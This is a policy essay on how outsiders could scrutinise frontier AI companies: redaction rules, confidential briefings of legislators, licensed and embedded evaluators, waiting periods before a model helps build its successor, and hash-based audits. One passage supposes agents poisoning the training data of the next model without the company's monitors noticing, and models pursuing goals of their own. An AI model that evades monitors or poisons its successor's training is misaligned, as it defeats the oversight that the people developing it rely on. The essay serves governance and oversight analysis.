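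California already has a useful rule for the remaining details. Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removes, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Someone with the right authority can then check the redactions later.

### Showing legislators in confidence

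A committee could instead read the full version of a document under supervision, as the British MPs have asked to do with METR's report on Anthropic. This would be most useful for confidential evaluations and for government work, where the executive has its own secrets and may not be a neutral judge of what to release. California's officials are already allowed to pass incident reports to the legislature.

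Companies object that politicians leak, and that few could interpret a chart of training efficiency. Committee members also have constituents who work in the industry or oppose it. A committee can partly answer these objections by hiring technical staff to read the documents first. It can also stick to questions that need little expertise, such as whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing sentence.

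The harder problem is deciding what committee members can do afterwards. If confidentiality rules stop them from saying anything, the public gains little from their knowledge. The terms should at least let the committee publish a verdict, even a single word, on whether the public version is misleading.

### Licensed verifiers

Under this option, a government licenses private organisations to inspect AI companies and decides what their inspections must achieve. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) proposed a general version in which private regulators would compete for companies' business under government supervision. A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

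Verifiers could examine confidential evaluations and security incidents in depth because they could read logs that a company would never publish. They could also hire specialists whom a government department would struggle to attract at public-sector pay.

However, a company that chooses and pays its verifier can shop around for a lenient one. Banks could do this before the 2008 financial crisis because they chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities. A regulator could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on all developers. It could also revoke the licence of a verifier that repeatedly fails to foresee incidents at its clients.

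Cotra's deeper concern, which a levy would not resolve, is that nobody has agreed what a company must show to prove that a model is safe, whereas financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards. Verifiers can already confirm simple facts, such as whether staff reviewed the changes to a training pipeline or whether the monitoring covers every agent, but a certificate that a model is "safe" would imply more knowledge than anyone has.

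### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company and see much of what its employees see. The best argument for them comes from Amodei himself, whom Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei noted in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator could find out what the company left out.

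Embedding an evaluator inside a company is the best way to see how it uses its models internally, because the evaluator can watch for months how staff supervise a model. It would also help check claims that outsiders have to take on trust. For example, Amodei said in November that no safety or security incident caused the delay to Anthropic's next model. An embedded evaluator could check that statement against the incident log and talk to the people on call.

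People who spend months with a company's staff may come to see things as the company does, particularly if they hope to work there. To guard against this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every power plant, limits how long each may stay at one site. AI companies could rotate evaluators in the same way and bar them from taking a job with the company for a year or two after their assignment ends.

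Publication is a bigger worry, because a company that can redact freely controls what the public learns, however much the evaluator saw. Anthropic has started a voluntary arrangement with METR, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry. Voluntary arrangements are least useful for the companies that most need watching, but a law could let a regulator or a judge decide what is redacted.

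### Releasing a model before it builds its successor

The remaining proposal would give ordinary users a role in scrutiny. Patel wants a law barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take their time over safeguards and choose not to release some models, but they could not use unreleased models in their research. Customers and independent researchers would then find many of a model's faults before it was used to build the next one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, suggests a simpler variant in which companies may use only publicly released models for internal research, with no additional wait.

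Amodei recommends that companies that develop a significantly more capable model wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Nobody outside the company would need to see the model during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times took as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with their rivals.

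The table applies the four rules to Mythos Preview. It starts the waiting periods on 24 February 2026, when wider internal use began, and treats Fable 5 as the public version, as Patel does.

| Rule | First day on which Mythos Preview could have helped build its successors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Brinton's public release | 9 June |
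| Patel's public release plus 90 days | 7 September |

Patel's date would have been even later, about 25 September, if the waiting period had paused while the government's order kept Fable 5 off the market from 12 to 30 June. Under such a rule, any official who could suspend a model's release could also halt its use in research. Supporters of a slower pace might welcome that, but a company in a lawsuit with the same government would not.

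Many people at AI companies would say that their best models are too dangerous to release. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous in the data centre where it designs its successor, and compares keeping it there to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it isn't safe to take to the park. Patel also argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone build a bioweapon, they won't catch a group of agents poisoning the data that trains the next model.

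Patel claims that the problems of public release are all a subset of those of internal research. This is persuasive for models that pursue goals of their own, but less so for misuse. A company may employ a few thousand people whose names it knows, while the public includes determined terrorists who can try a million prompts. A model could therefore be too risky to sell but reasonably safe for vetted staff to use.

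The rule might also reveal less than intended. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use them to catch up. But outsiders could not then test the ability that matters most for building a successor. A company could even release a heavily restricted version just to start the clock. To prevent both, the law would have to specify how similar the two versions must be and let some evaluators test the model without its restrictions.

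Supporters of waiting periods have also given somewhat different estimates of how much they would delay AI progress. Gould and Bostock calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Eli Lifland estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm either one.

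For outside scrutiny, the information available to people during the wait matters more than the delay itself. On its own, Amodei's version gives the company's testers more time but gives outsiders no information, not even a way to check that the company had waited.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a neat answer to that problem. The company would calculate a hash of each new version, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and file it with an auditor. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at perhaps 10 and rising to as many as 90. Nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash, so filing one gives away almost nothing. But if anyone changes a single weight, the hash changes too, and an auditor can later check whether the model that staff are using is one the company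 filed in time.

The hash can't reveal a model that the company never filed. An auditor would also need access to the company's servers, or an employee willing to report the omission. Enforcing Patel's and Brinton's rules would require the same, and somebody would also have to establish what counts as using a model to build its successor. An engineer who asks an unreleased model to fix a bug in the training code has probably broken the rules, but outsiders would never know.

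### One measurement in several versions

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3). The table uses this estimate as an example to show how a company and an evaluator could divide a finding and its evidence among five audiences.

| Audience | Version | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The estimate and its range, what it measures, AI's rough share, and whether the hidden evidence raised or lowered it | Judge how urgent the problem is, and notice misleading claims |
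| Legislators, in confidence | The forecasts and likely bottlenecks, in words, and the reason for each redaction | Decide how soon a law has to take effect |
| Regulator or licensed verifier | Monthly scores of internal models, with data on computing, staff and AI use | Repeat the calculation with different assumptions |
| Embedded evaluator | The original records, and permission to question staff | Check that the data are complete |
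| Rival companies | The public version | Little that they could not work out from published scores |

The public needs the range as well as the estimate. At 1.9 times the old pace, progress that used to take a year takes 6.3 months. At 1.3 times it takes 9.2 months, and at 3 times it takes 4 months. Anthropic said in August that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two, which is consistent with anything from six months to a full year.

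Legislators need to know what may happen next. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, at 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would make as much progress as it used to make in about 34 months. If the confidential forecasts predicted further acceleration, legislators might decide that 18 months is too long. They could act on the forecasts without learning which training methods had caused the acceleration.

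The regulator's version carries the most commercial risk, because a rival could use monthly data on computing and staff to work out which investments had succeeded. Only a few people should be able to open it, on the regulator's computers, and the regulator should record who does. An embedded evaluator could look at the same data without taking it out of the company's building, but would also have to ask what was missing from it.

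Anthropic's stock-market listing complicates these arrangements. News of a large unpublished speed-up could move the share price, so anyone who receives the fuller versions may hold inside information, which they must not trade on. In the United States, this applies to members of Congress too. The more people a company briefs in private, the stronger the case for giving everyone the headline figure on the same day.

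In November 2026 the public got most of the first version. METR saw much of the material in the third and fourth, but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. The British MPs who asked for more got the same version as the public.
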